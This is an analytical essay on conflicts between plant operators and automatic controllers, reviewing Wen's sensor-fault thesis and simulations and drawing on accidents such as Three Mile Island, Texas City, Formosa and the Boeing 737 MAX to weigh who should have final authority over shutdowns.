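Rules about who may order a shutdown matter only when the operator and the controller would act differently, and a faulty sensor is a common cause of such conflicts. A controller gets all its information about the plant from its sensors, so it responds to a false reading just as it would to a true one. An operator who has a second gauge, or can see the equipment, may realise that the reading is wrong and try to do the opposite of what the controller is doing.

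Wen's doctoral thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (2023), tried to give engineers a way to measure this kind of clash. Its chapter on sensor faults first appeared in 2022 as an article with five co-authors. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023), a short overview of the same theory, uses "AI" for any system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator, the device that moves a valve. The simulations in the thesis use ordinary controllers. A learned model would receive the same false readings, but the simulations don't show how it would respond.

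### From a false reading to opposite actions

A conflict usually develops in three steps, according to Wen. The operator and the controller observe different values, interpret the situation differently, and then act differently. Suppose a separator's target level is 0.50 m. The transmitter, the sensor that sends the level to the controller, reads 0.60 m, while the operator's gauge shows 0.45 m. The controller treats the level as too high and reduces the flow into the vessel. The operator thinks the level is too low and wants to increase the flow. Each response is sensible given the reading it is based on. The overview cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example from aviation.

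A conflict can also begin when the operator and the controller interpret the same level differently. Suppose both readings are 0.45 m. The controller lets in more oil, because that is its only response to a low level. The operator has noticed that the outlet flow has not changed, suspects a leak, and wants to stop the inflow. A better level sensor would not prevent this disagreement. Sometimes the conflict begins with an action, as when an operator makes a mistake during start-up or maintenance, or somebody sabotages the plant.

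An ordinary controller does little interpretation because it only compares a number with a target, but newer systems that use language models to diagnose faults do much more. *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on such systems for chemical plants, warns that earlier designs can still blame the wrong fault or choose an unsuitable action, even when they test the action in a simulation first. It adds that the right response depends on the state of the process, the equipment available and who has the authority to intervene, as well as the diagnosis. An operator and an AI could therefore agree on the reading and its cause but still choose different actions.

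### How a level sensor can fail

The thesis lists six types of sensor fault, taken from a 1989 article by Yung and Clarke. In the formulas below, x(t) is what a healthy sensor would read at time t. The examples assume that the real level starts at 0.50 m.

| Fault | Reading at time t | What the separator's transmitter shows |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit | 0 | An empty vessel |
| Open circuit | ∞ | An impossibly high level; in practice, one end of the scale |
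| Stuck | x(t₀), the value when it froze | 0.50 m, even after the real level has moved |
| Bias | x(t) + Δ, where Δ is constant | 0.55 m, if the sensor reads 5 cm too high |
| Cyclic | x(t) + e, where e is a random error | Values scattered around 0.50 m |
| Drift | x(t) + e(t), where the error e(t) changes over time | 0.50 m at first, then 0.53 m, then 0.56 m |

The name "cyclic fault" is misleading, because the fault's formula describes random scatter. The overview adds a delay fault, in which the reading is temporarily wrong.

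Short and open circuits are the easiest to notice because the reading jumps to an implausible value. A stuck sensor looks normal while the level is steady. The controller can make a bias harder to see. If the transmitter reads 5 cm too high, the controller cuts the inflow until the reading returns to 0.50 m, which leaves the real level at 0.45 m while the control-room screen shows the vessel on target. A slow drift can have the same effect, except that the real level keeps moving away from the target. Wen uses drift in the main simulation, as the fault that best represents the variability of the others.

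The operator can misread the level too. The overview therefore describes the disagreement in terms of two errors:

observation difference = error in the controller's reading − error in the operator's reading

Falsified readings from a cyberattack add to the first error in the same way as a sensor fault.

If the operator reads the level from a screen that shows the same transmitter's signal, the two errors in this formula are equal and their difference is zero. The model then shows no conflict, although both the operator and the controller are wrong. It can detect a false reading only if the operator has an independent source, such as a gauge on the vessel or a colleague standing beside it. Agreement between the operator and the controller is therefore weak evidence that the sensors are right.

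### Measuring the disagreement

Wen uses two main variables. With x for the observed level, u for the valve setting, C for the controller and H for the human operator, they are:

observation difference: dₓ(t) = x_C(t) − x_H(t)

action difference: dᵤ(t) = u_C(t) − u_H(t)

Readings scatter a little even when nothing is wrong. In the model, this scatter follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and an observation difference of more than σ in either direction counts as a conflict. On the simulated separator, σ is 1 cm.

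This limit is strict because about 32% of values in a normal distribution lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, so even a healthy plant would exceed it on about one reading in three. According to the thesis, the limit may be too strict, but its sensitivity is useful for predicting trouble. In the simulation, a conflict also cannot begin until an alarm sounds, which happens after the transmitter's reading leaves its normal range of 0.47 to 0.53 m (three standard deviations on either side of the target).

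Widening the limit to three standard deviations would reduce the false signals from about one reading in three to one in 370, but it would also delay the warning. In the worst of the simulated cases, the two readings move apart by about 0.6 mm a second, so the warning would come a little over half a minute later. That delay seems acceptable in a case that takes several minutes to turn into an accident, though it might not be in a faster process.

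For actions, the limit is |g′(x₀)|σ, where g is the rule that turns a reading into a valve setting and g′(x₀) is how steeply the setting changes near the target level x₀. If σ is 1 centimetre and the rule moves the valve by 2 percentage points per centimetre of level, a difference of more than 2 percentage points counts as an action conflict. The formula assumes that the operator and the controller follow the same rule, so they can act differently only if their readings differ. It doesn't cover an operator who sees the same level as the controller but suspects a leak, although the theory allows for such cases.

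The model also tests whether a conflict is getting worse. It smooths the difference, d, over time and takes its slope, d′. Outside the limit, the conflict is growing if d and d′ have the same sign and shrinking if they have opposite signs. For example, if a transmitter reads 3 cm above the operator's gauge and the difference is still rising, d and d′ are both positive and the conflict is growing. If d is −3 cm and d′ is positive, the readings are converging. A slope of zero means the conflict is at a turning point or has stopped changing.

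In Wen's theory, an action conflict requires a confirmed fault in the process, with both readings outside the normal range. It also requires the controller to have equal or higher priority than the operator, because an operator with higher priority could take over the valve.

The precondition about priority limits where the theory applies. On an ordinary separator, switching the controller to manual stops it from counteracting the operator, so an action conflict could occur only if the operator did not use the switch or the switch did not work. The risk is greater in a plant whose designers have left out the manual setting, made it slow to reach, or allowed the controller to block it.

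### Three faults on one separator

The simulated separator is 1 m tall and has a cross-section of 1 m². A pressure-based transmitter sends the level to the controller, and the operator reads a separate tubular gauge on the vessel. The target level is 0.50 m, with the valve half open. In the simulation's equations, this valve regulates the flow into the vessel, so opening it raises the level, whereas opening the outlet valve in the earlier examples lowers it. The operator and the controller can adjust the simulated valve at the same time.

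The simulated controller is a PID controller, the most common type in process plants. It responds to the current gap between the reading and the target, how long the gap has lasted, and how fast it is changing. A proportional controller, which responds only to the current gap, represents the operator. The simulation lasts 3,000 seconds and includes three separate transmitter faults.

In Case 1, a fouled transmitter's reading climbs from 500 s, although the real level is normal. The alarm sounds at 600 s. The operator sees a normal level on the gauge and suspects that sand in the crude oil has fouled the transmitter. At 800 s the operator flushes it with a built-in device, and by 900 s its reading is normal again. Neither the operator nor the controller moves the valve, so Wen counts this as only an observation conflict.

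It is hard to see why the controller would do nothing in this case, because a working controller responds to every reading, with or without an alarm. It would have cut the inflow as the reading rose, which would have lowered the real level and might have kept the false reading below the alarm limit. The same fault in a real plant could therefore do more harm and give less warning.

In case 2, the operator finds the fault in time. The transmitter's reading starts to fall at 1200 s and triggers the alarm at 1300 s. The operator's gauge also shows a falling level, but the two readings differ widely. The controller opens the valve to let in more oil, while the operator tries to stop it from opening too far. At 1600 s the operator discovers that the transmitter is wrong and resets it, and by 1700 s the level is back to normal.

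In Case 2 the operator and the controller agree on the direction of the problem but not its size. A controller that read the level as too low would have let in too much oil, so the false reading does not explain why the real level was falling. Something else must have been draining the vessel, and the thesis does not name it.

In Case 3, the transmitter shows a rising level from 2000 s. The alarm sounds at 2060 s, while the operator's gauge shows the level falling. For more than seven minutes, the controller keeps closing the valve and the operator keeps opening it. By 2500 s the transmitter reads 0.72 m, 0.30 m above the operator's reading. The valve then breaks and goes fully open, and the tank overflows at 2520 s.

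The operator was right about the level in Case 3. The level on the gauge fell, as it would if the controller was cutting the inflow in response to a false high reading. Without the operator's resistance, the vessel might have emptied and let high-pressure gas into the tank downstream. But the struggle between operator and controller replaced that danger with the risk of overfilling the vessel.

The test for a shrinking conflict fails during the final 20 seconds. As the tank fills, the difference between the readings drops to zero, so the test would indicate that the conflict was resolving while oil was spilling. Wen recognises that this result is meaningless. A monitoring program based on the test would need another way to tell a repaired sensor from a full tank.

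The simulated vessel also has no safety instrumented system, such as a high-level trip, which could have stopped the inflow even after the control valve broke. Case 3 is therefore evidence of what can happen in the basic control layer when the layers behind it are missing. It does not show how likely a spill is at a plant that has them.

### What do the risk values mean?

Wen calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 for Case 3, using the observation difference. When the transmitter reads higher than the operator's gauge by more than σ, the formulas come to:

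P = (F(d) − 0.841) / (1 − 0.841)

S = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10)

R = P × S

P is the conflict probability, S the severity and R the risk. F(d) is the share of ordinary scatter that lies below the difference d, and 0.841 is the value of F at one standard deviation. The thesis writes S as the inverse of a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10, which simplifies to the expression above. It gives these values:

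| Time | Observation difference | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 s | 0.02 m | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2060 s (alarm) | 0.04 m | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2080 s | 0.05 m | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2500 s (valve fails) | 0.30 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row does not quite match the formula. A difference of 0.02 m is two standard deviations, for which F is 0.977. The probability should then be 0.136 / 0.159, or about 0.86, but the table has 0.70. Rounding may explain this, because a difference of 0.0167 m gives 0.70 and rounds to 0.02 m. But a difference of exactly 0.02 m would give a risk of 0.15 instead of 0.09, so about 3 mm on a level gauge makes a large difference to the score.

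P measures how hard it is to explain the difference as ordinary scatter, which could help detect a bad sensor. It is not a probability in the sense that safety engineers use in a layer of protection analysis, because it has no connection to how many times a year the sensor fails or how often a fault leads to a spill. An engineer therefore could not multiply P by the failure probability of a trip to get the frequency of an accident.

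The severity estimate is less well supported. Wen assumes the shape of the curve and calculates severity from P alone, without accounting for how much oil could escape, the pressure in the vessel or whether anyone is nearby. Wen also assumes the parameter of 10. Changing it to 2 would raise the risk at 2030 s from 0.09 to about 0.32, and changing it to 20 would lower it to about 0.04, with no change in the plant.

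Case 1 shows the effect of leaving consequences out of the risk calculation. The thesis reports that the readings moved apart by 0.00051 m a second between 500 s and 800 s, which comes to about 15 cm. By the same formulas, the risk would be 1.00, as high as for the fault that ended in a spill, even though the real level stayed normal throughout and the operator fixed the fouled transmitter by flushing it.

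The score also rises much faster than the danger. It reaches 0.77 20 seconds after the alarm and, if the readings keep separating at the same rate, passes 0.9 within a minute of the alarm. In Case 3, the valve failed 440 seconds after the alarm. The operator fixed the problem 200 seconds after the alarm in Case 1 and 300 seconds after it in Case 2, so by the simulation's own timings there was time to do the same in Case 3, although Wen concludes that the operator did not have enough time to respond effectively. A high score may show that the readings are almost certainly in conflict, but it does not measure how soon an accident will happen.

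### Scoring a difference in interpretation

A later chapter of the thesis measures conflicts over interpretation by applying a different model to the same separator. The model lists possible interpretations and assigns each one a probability for the controller and another for the operator. It then calculates the distance between the two sets of probabilities with cross-entropy, which machine-learning engineers use to compare a model's predictions with the right answers.

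In this simulation, a logic error at 2001 s raises the controller's proportional gain from 0.2 to 6, so it responds far too strongly to any gap between the reading and the target. The model gives a conflict probability of 0.62, a severity of 2.46 and a risk of 1.52, which is above the 0.5 threshold for action. The alarm is reasonable because a controller with that gain could make the level swing badly.

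The exact numbers mean little, however. The probability formula in effect takes the twentieth root of the distance as a share of its maximum, so the distance at 2001 s, only about 0.006% of the maximum, becomes a probability of 62%. The severity formula also differs from the one for sensor faults and, unlike that one, allows risks above 1. The overview proposes a third version, S = eᵈ − 1, where d is the distance between the operator and the controller. A plant manager therefore cannot tell which conflict is more urgent by comparing a risk of 1.52 from one model with a risk of 0.77 from another.

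Wen acknowledges that nobody can directly observe how an operator interprets a situation. The proposed solution is to compare everything by its effect on process variables such as the level, but the overview concedes that this is debatable. An operator who distrusts a reading may leave the valve alone for several minutes while waiting for a colleague to check the gauge. The level would look the same if the operator had noticed nothing.

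### The simulated operator and the broken valve

The simulated operator is a proportional controller that can only adjust the valve. It cannot suspect sand, find a faulty transmitter or ask for help, so the repairs in Cases 1 and 2 are part of the scenario, not its decisions. In real work, dealing with a failed instrument involves more people. In one scenario in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, the operator calls a supervisor, and a field operator then repairs the fault while the control room keeps the reactor's temperature under control.

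The equations do not explain the spill either, because they relate the valve's opening to the level of oil and have no term for wear, friction or force on the valve. Wen must therefore have added the failure at 2500 s to the scenario. Repeated contradictory commands could plausibly wear out a valve, but the simulation does not show that they would, or how long it would take.

The timing of the overflow also suggests that the scenario set the pace of the accident more than the physics did. According to the published equation for the valve's effect on the level, a valve that jumped from half open to fully open would soon raise the level by about 0.4 m a second. From the operator's last reading of 0.42 m, the tank would be full in about three seconds, but in the simulation it takes 20.

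These weaknesses do not undermine the basic mechanism, which needs only a false reading, an operator with a better source of information, and a valve that both the operator and the controller can move. The simulation illustrates that mechanism clearly, and the thesis describes its models as illustrative and calls for studies with real data from several industries. Wen and Khan again used a two-phase separator in their later work on resolving such conflicts, so the theory still rests largely on one simple piece of equipment with one level to control.

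### Who was right about the level?

The choice of faults is the simulation's most important limitation for deciding who should have the last word. In all three cases the transmitter is wrong and the operator has the better reading. Wen leaves human error out of the main simulation because it is difficult to predict and quantify. Giving the operator the last word looks like the obvious answer under these conditions because that answer is effectively built into the simulation.

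Suppose instead that the transmitter is accurate and the tubular gauge is blocked, so the gauge still shows 0.50 m while the real level rises to 0.70 m. The observation difference is +0.20 m, the same as if the gauge were right and the transmitter read 20 cm too high. The formulas give both situations the same risk score. But while the operator should overrule the controller if the transmitter is wrong, doing so when the gauge is blocked would override an action meant to prevent an overflow.

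A third, independent measurement could distinguish the two situations, but only if it did not share the fault. An operator might compare the flows in and out of the vessel, or send someone to look at it. These checks take time, and the controller may make the problem worse if it keeps acting on its own reading in the meantime. If it stops, the operator has to control the level by hand while working out which instrument is right.

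Operators can have this kind of doubt even when they have formal priority over the AI. The operators at Yokkaichi had priority, so by Wen's precondition they could not have had an action conflict with the AI. Yet some still phoned to ask if they could stop it. Such a disagreement would not appear in the valve settings, because the AI keeps control of the valves while the operator hesitates.

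## What goes wrong when the operator has the last word?

Accident investigators have documented cases in which people misread a plant and overruled equipment that was responding correctly, or kept a unit running when they had the authority to stop it. Giving the operator the last word looks safe in Wen's simulations because the operator there always has the better reading. None of the plants below used an AI controller. Their automatic systems followed fixed rules, so it is easier to tell what the equipment would have done if people had left it alone.

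### Overruling a safety system that was right

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania is among the best-documented cases of operators overruling a safety system. Early on March 28, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, but the fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling. Rising pressure had already opened a relief valve, which should have closed 13 seconds into the accident but stuck open and let cooling water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

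A lamp in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the lamp showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close.

About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure started the emergency injection pumps, which delivered about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The reactor had no instrument that showed whether water covered the core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system. This level was rising, so they concluded that the system had too much water and cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the reactor was losing water through the open valve. As the remaining water began to boil, steam pushed some of it into the pressurizer and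 kept the level there high.

The rising level was real. The operators acted against the automatic injection system because they were responding to level, while it was responding to pressure. In Wen's terms this was a conflict of interpretation, and a more accurate pressurizer gauge would not have prevented it. The Commission concluded that if the operators had not cut back the injection, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. Instead it partly melted, although the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the radioactive releases as small, with no detectable effects on health.

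The operators' mistake followed from their training, which had taught them never to let the cooling system fill completely with water because its pressure would then be hard to control. They also dismissed the clearest sign of the leak, a high temperature in the relief valve's drain pipe, because a small leak had kept that pipe hot for some time before the accident. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, and one procedure listed 200°F as evidence of an open valve.

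In April 2004, an operator at Formosa Plastics' plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, overrode an interlock without being misled by a false reading. The plant made PVC in 24 nearly identical reactors, according to an American Institute of Chemical Engineers bulletin for plant workers (AIChE, 2013). The operator was cleaning an empty reactor but went to the wrong one and tried to open its bottom valve. That reactor was full of hot, reacting vinyl chloride, and the interlock held the valve shut because the reactor was under pressure.

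SafeChE's *Formosa Plastics Vinyl Chloride Release* (2021), a teaching case, notes that the operator did not ask why the valve was stuck. He forced it open with an air hose that the plant kept for emergencies. H2tools (2025) reports that the explosion killed five workers and seriously injured three. The interlock would have kept the valve closed if the operator had not bypassed it.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that an operator at Illiopolis had bypassed a bottom-valve interlock two months earlier and released a large amount of vinyl chloride. The company decided that the interlock needed more controls but had not added them by April.

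The interlock was meant to protect against an operator opening the wrong valve, but with the hose within reach, a single mistake about which reactor he was standing at could both create the danger and defeat the protection. This is a common-cause failure. An operator who is sure that a reactor is empty is also likely to think that an interlock holding its valve shut is faulty. A layer of protection analysis would multiply the chance of opening the wrong valve by the chance that the interlock fails, as if the two were independent.

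### Believing a false reading

At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, the operators had a false reading and no working gauge to check it against. On March 23, 2005, they were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance and filling a distillation tower 170 feet tall. The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. Once the liquid had risen above the instrument, the reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the tower warmed up. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the readings with the levels that investigators calculated afterwards:

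| Time | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift, after filling | 99% | 9 ft | 13 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.7 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The operator at the control board believed the reading, because in his experience the level normally fell as the tower heated up. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded but was broken, and he took its silence as confirmation that the reading was right. The tower's sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for years because of residue. He kept the outlet valve shut for about three hours. He thought a colleague had told him not to send the liquid to storage, and he wanted to keep the level high because a low level could damage the furnace.

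The start-up procedure required the outlet valve to be under automatic control, with a target level of 50%. The level reading was still 78% ten minutes before the tower overflowed, so a controller would have kept the valve open all morning. When the operator opened it, liquid flowed out at up to 27,500 barrels a day, while about 20,500 came in. The controller could therefore probably have prevented the overflow even with the faulty transmitter, because the reading was too low but stayed above the target.

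Automatic control also had drawbacks here. In earlier start-ups the level had swung widely, and operators had switched to manual because they feared losing the liquid and tripping the furnace. A storage-area log also recorded that a tank for this liquid was filling up, which a controller reading only the tower's level could not have accounted for. But a furnace trip would have ended this start-up safely.

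The operator began to open the valve at 12:42, and liquid started to leave the tower at 12:59. By then the liquid was hot, and as it left, it warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The extra heat made the liquid still in the tower expand, so opening the valve, which was the correct action but came too late, helped cause the overflow. The tower overflowed at 1:14, and six minutes later the escaped vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

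The control system had the data that would have shown the reading was false. Feed was entering at about 20,000 barrels, or 840,000 gallons, a day. The tower held roughly 910 gallons per foot of height, so with the outlet shut the level would rise by about 38 feet an hour. Starting from 13 feet at 9:51, it should have reached about 67 feet by 11:16, which matches the CSB's figure. A faulty flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even after subtracting that flow, the calculated level is more than 50 feet. The control system displayed the inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

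HSE had recommended such a calculation after an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. *Explosion et incendies*, a Belgian government note from Direction risques chimiques, recounts that an electrical storm had disrupted the site and staff had shut down every unit except one. In that unit, a low liquid level had caused several valves to close. One stayed closed after the level recovered, although the control system displayed it as open. The operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel with a blocked outlet.

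The excess liquid overloaded the flare system, where a corroded pipe gave way and released about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports 26 injuries and a rebuilding cost of about £48 million. It says the toll was low because the explosion happened on a Sunday, when few people were on site.

Leaving the plant to its control system would probably not have helped at Milford Haven, because that system gave the false valve position. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, the display did not show the valve's actual position. An AI controller that relied on the displayed position would make the same mistake as the operators, unless it also checked whether liquid was arriving downstream.

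### Alarm floods

Milford Haven is also the standard example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. If each alarm took 10 seconds to read and understand, two operators doing nothing else could handle only 12 a minute. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also blames control-room displays that gave no overview of the process, which left the operators to work out what was happening from the alarms and individual readings.

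More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages of the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind events. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave no useful information.

During a flood of alarms, the chance that an operator misses any particular one is much higher than the one in ten usually assumed. Because the chance rises for every alarm at once, a plant that counts an operator's response as a safeguard against ten different hazards may lose all ten safeguards in the same few minutes. IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary* therefore recommends limiting the total number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor.

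Recent accidents have involved the same problems. CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), on a 2018 fire in Texas, lists alarm management, the response to alarms and the disabling of interlocks among its safety issues. CSB (2025), looking back at Texas City twenty years later, connects it to a 2022 release of naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Operators there had received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or about five a minute. This rate was much lower than the peak at Milford Haven, but it lasted for a whole shift.

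### Authority that nobody uses

The authority to shut down a plant doesn't protect it if people are unwilling to use it. In August 2012 workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leak in a pipe carrying hot oil. A small leak doesn't necessarily push pressure or temperature past the limits that trigger an automatic shutdown, so the decision fell to the people on site. ISHN's *CSB*, a trade-magazine report on the investigation, describes how managers, engineers and technicians kept the unit running while they looked for the source of the leak, hoping to clamp the pipe. Firefighters pulled off the insulation, at first with a pike pole that probably punctured the pipe.

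Corrosion had thinned the pipe far more than the people standing around it knew, and it then ruptured. The vapour cloud and fire endangered 19 employees, and about 15,000 people in the surrounding area sought medical treatment over the following weeks.

Published summaries of the investigation disagree about Chevron's rules. ISHN reports that the procedure was to shut down first and then look for the cause, whereas AIHA's *CSB Recommendations for Refinery Safety* reports that Chevron had no formal protocol for leaks. In either case, employees had what the company called Stop Work Authority. CSB's *Status Change Summary* blames both their reluctance to use it and decisions that favoured running the unit despite hazardous leaks. East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond* reports that worker surveys had revealed this reluctance. California's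 later rule on who may order a shutdown strengthened the formal authority, but Chevron's employees already had such authority and were reluctant to use it.

Perez describes a similar failure with much simpler equipment. In February 2026 a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Unlike those passengers, who had nothing to lose by pressing the button, a refinery worker who stops a unit may have to justify a large loss to a manager.

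Experience can also teach people that it is safe to continue. Suppose one in a hundred leaks of a certain kind leads to a rupture. A crew that keeps the plant running through such leaks will nearly always seem to have been right, so anyone who calls for a shutdown will nearly always look like they wasted money. At Texas City, the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in 15 of the unit's last 19 start-ups, including the fatal one. Managers had not treated any of the earlier cases as abnormal.

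Cost-cutting added to the pressure at Texas City. BP had merged two control-board jobs into one, and it estimated that the remaining operator would need 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift to run his three units during steady operation. On the day of the explosion, he was also managing a start-up. By then, operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

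Operators sometimes override safety systems with their managers' consent. Before an explosion at Bayer's pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008, workers bypassed an interlock during a start-up, as they had done before with managers' knowledge, ISHN reports. The interlock would have kept a highly reactive chemical out of a vessel that nobody had filled with solvent. Managers were also responsible, because they could have forbidden the bypass but had accepted it as the way to start the unit.

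### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is excessive trust in an automated system, which supervisors are meant to resist under the EU AI Act. It leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the system gave no warning, and an error of commission by following a wrong instruction or indication despite evidence against it.

The operator at Texas City made two clear errors of omission. He took the silence of the broken high-level alarm as evidence that the level was falling. Later, when the tower's pressure jumped, he noticed that the alarm on the drum that collects released liquid had not sounded, and he kept believing that the problem was trapped gas. At Three Mile Island, the operators trusted the valve lamp over the hot drain pipe, which was closer to an error of commission.

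An operator can trust a wrong reading without being biased. The Texas City operator had no working gauge to compare with the transmitter, and most of what he saw matched earlier start-ups. He could have questioned the flow readings, but nobody had given him a procedure for calculating how much liquid was in the tower. Accident reports are poor evidence of how strong the bias is, because they rarely include people who had the same misleading display and realised it was wrong. Experiments with AI advice can measure the bias better.

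Formosa shows the opposite problem. The operator trusted the interlock too little and would have been safe deferring to it. Training operators to question automatic equipment might therefore prevent an accident like Texas City but cause one like Formosa. More specific advice works for both cases. Operators should find out why the equipment contradicts their judgment before overriding it, and check a second measurement before relying on it. At Formosa, the operator could have read the number and the pressure on the reactor in less time than it takes to connect a hose.

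### Losing the skill to take over

Even an operator who correctly distrusts the controller must be able to run the process without it. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes this harder. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. These include taking over when the automatic system fails, often when the process is hardest to control.

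An operator who takes over needs to be skilled at manual control and diagnosis. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a controller may perform like a beginner. Operators need diagnostic skill to choose between recovering the process and shutting it down. They learn it largely by handling the process and seeing how it responds, and a good controller leaves them little opportunity to do that.

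This problem gets worse as the controller gets better. Yokkaichi's operators used to adjust the column's two valves about every 15 minutes. After more than four years of AI control, an operator who switches the AI off has to resume that work with much less recent practice, and newer staff may never have done it for a full shift. The company has not published any test of how well its operators can still run the column by hand. Regular practice is the obvious remedy, but the column uses more steam during each hour of practice than it would under AI control.

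Loss of skill is not the best explanation for the accidents above. The Texas City operator had carried out four start-ups in the previous five years, and the crew at Three Mile Island did what they had practised. Bainbridge's argument is more a warning about plants where automation has taken over most of the work. Testing it would require long-term measurements of operators in AI-controlled plants.

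### What operators notice that sensors miss

The case for giving operators the last word is that they can learn things about a plant that the controller cannot, by smelling a leak, hearing a pump running badly, or walking to a vessel and looking at it. People could see the leak at Richmond before any trip responded to it. At Texas City, operators first learned over the radio that liquid was pouring from the drum's stack. The drum's high-level alarm did not register until the explosion. The two operators who heard the radio message began cutting off fuel to the furnace about 15 seconds later, but they had almost no time left.

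A person who arrives late can also see what the original crew has missed. At Three Mile Island, the crew explained away the hot drain pipe and took more than two hours to close a backup valve behind the stuck one. Accounts differ on why they finally closed it. An engineer on a conference call may have prompted them with a question, or a supervisor arriving for the next shift may have suggested it.

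A similar incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, in September 1977, had ended much better. A relief valve of the same kind stuck open. About two minutes in, the operators shut the reactor down by hand because they did not like what they were seeing, according to *A Little Background*, a blog by the commentator Devanney. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, which stopped the loss of water.

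Davis-Besse is only partly a success for human judgement. The President's Commission found that its operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection, for the same reason the Three Mile Island crew did 18 months later. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so there was much less heat to remove. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core.

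It is hard to find a clear case of a process plant operator preventing an accident by overruling a working automatic system. The 2019 fire at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery comes close. After a pipe ruptured and the escaping vapour caught fire, a control room operator quickly triggered a system that drained most of the unit's highly toxic hydrofluoric acid into a separate vessel, which probably prevented a much larger release. But no controller was acting to keep the acid in the unit, so the operator used their authority to start a protective action, not to overrule a machine. At Three Mile Island, Formosa and Bayer, by contrast, people did harm by holding back a protective action.

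Successful overrides may be common even though few appear in the public record. A correct intervention may leave only a line in a logbook, while a failure can lead to an official investigation and a report of several hundred pages. Unnecessary shutdowns also go largely unreported because they usually interrupt production without killing anyone. To learn how often operators are right when they overrule a controller, a company would have to record every override, including those after which nothing happened, and check afterwards what the process was doing at the time.

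## What goes wrong when the controller has the last word?

If nobody can overrule a controller in time, it carries out a wrong action as reliably as a right one. Wen's best-known example of a conflict between operator and controller is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Wen calls the software involved AI, but it followed a fixed rule and was not trained on data.

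### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air, called a high angle of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. When a sensor showed an angle of attack above a limit, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS.

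On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20° higher than the right one. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, MCAS then pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, and the pilots reversed the movement with switches on their control wheels. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It did this more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots did not fully reverse the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed the following March, the two sensors differed by 59°.

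The pilots on both flights could disconnect MCAS with a pair of cutout switches. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had faced the same sensor fault, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew apparently used them too, but the stabiliser stayed nose-down where MCAS had left it, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight data suggest that the switches were on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then moved the stabiliser nose-down once more.

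The pilots had formal authority over MCAS, and one crew used that authority successfully, so Wen's statement that the system "prevented the pilot from pulling up manually" is too simple. But each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position. According to FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the redesigned aircraft, several commands could leave the aircraft so far out of balance that pulling on the column was not enough. MCAS could therefore have the last word in practice if the pilots did not use the cutout switches early.

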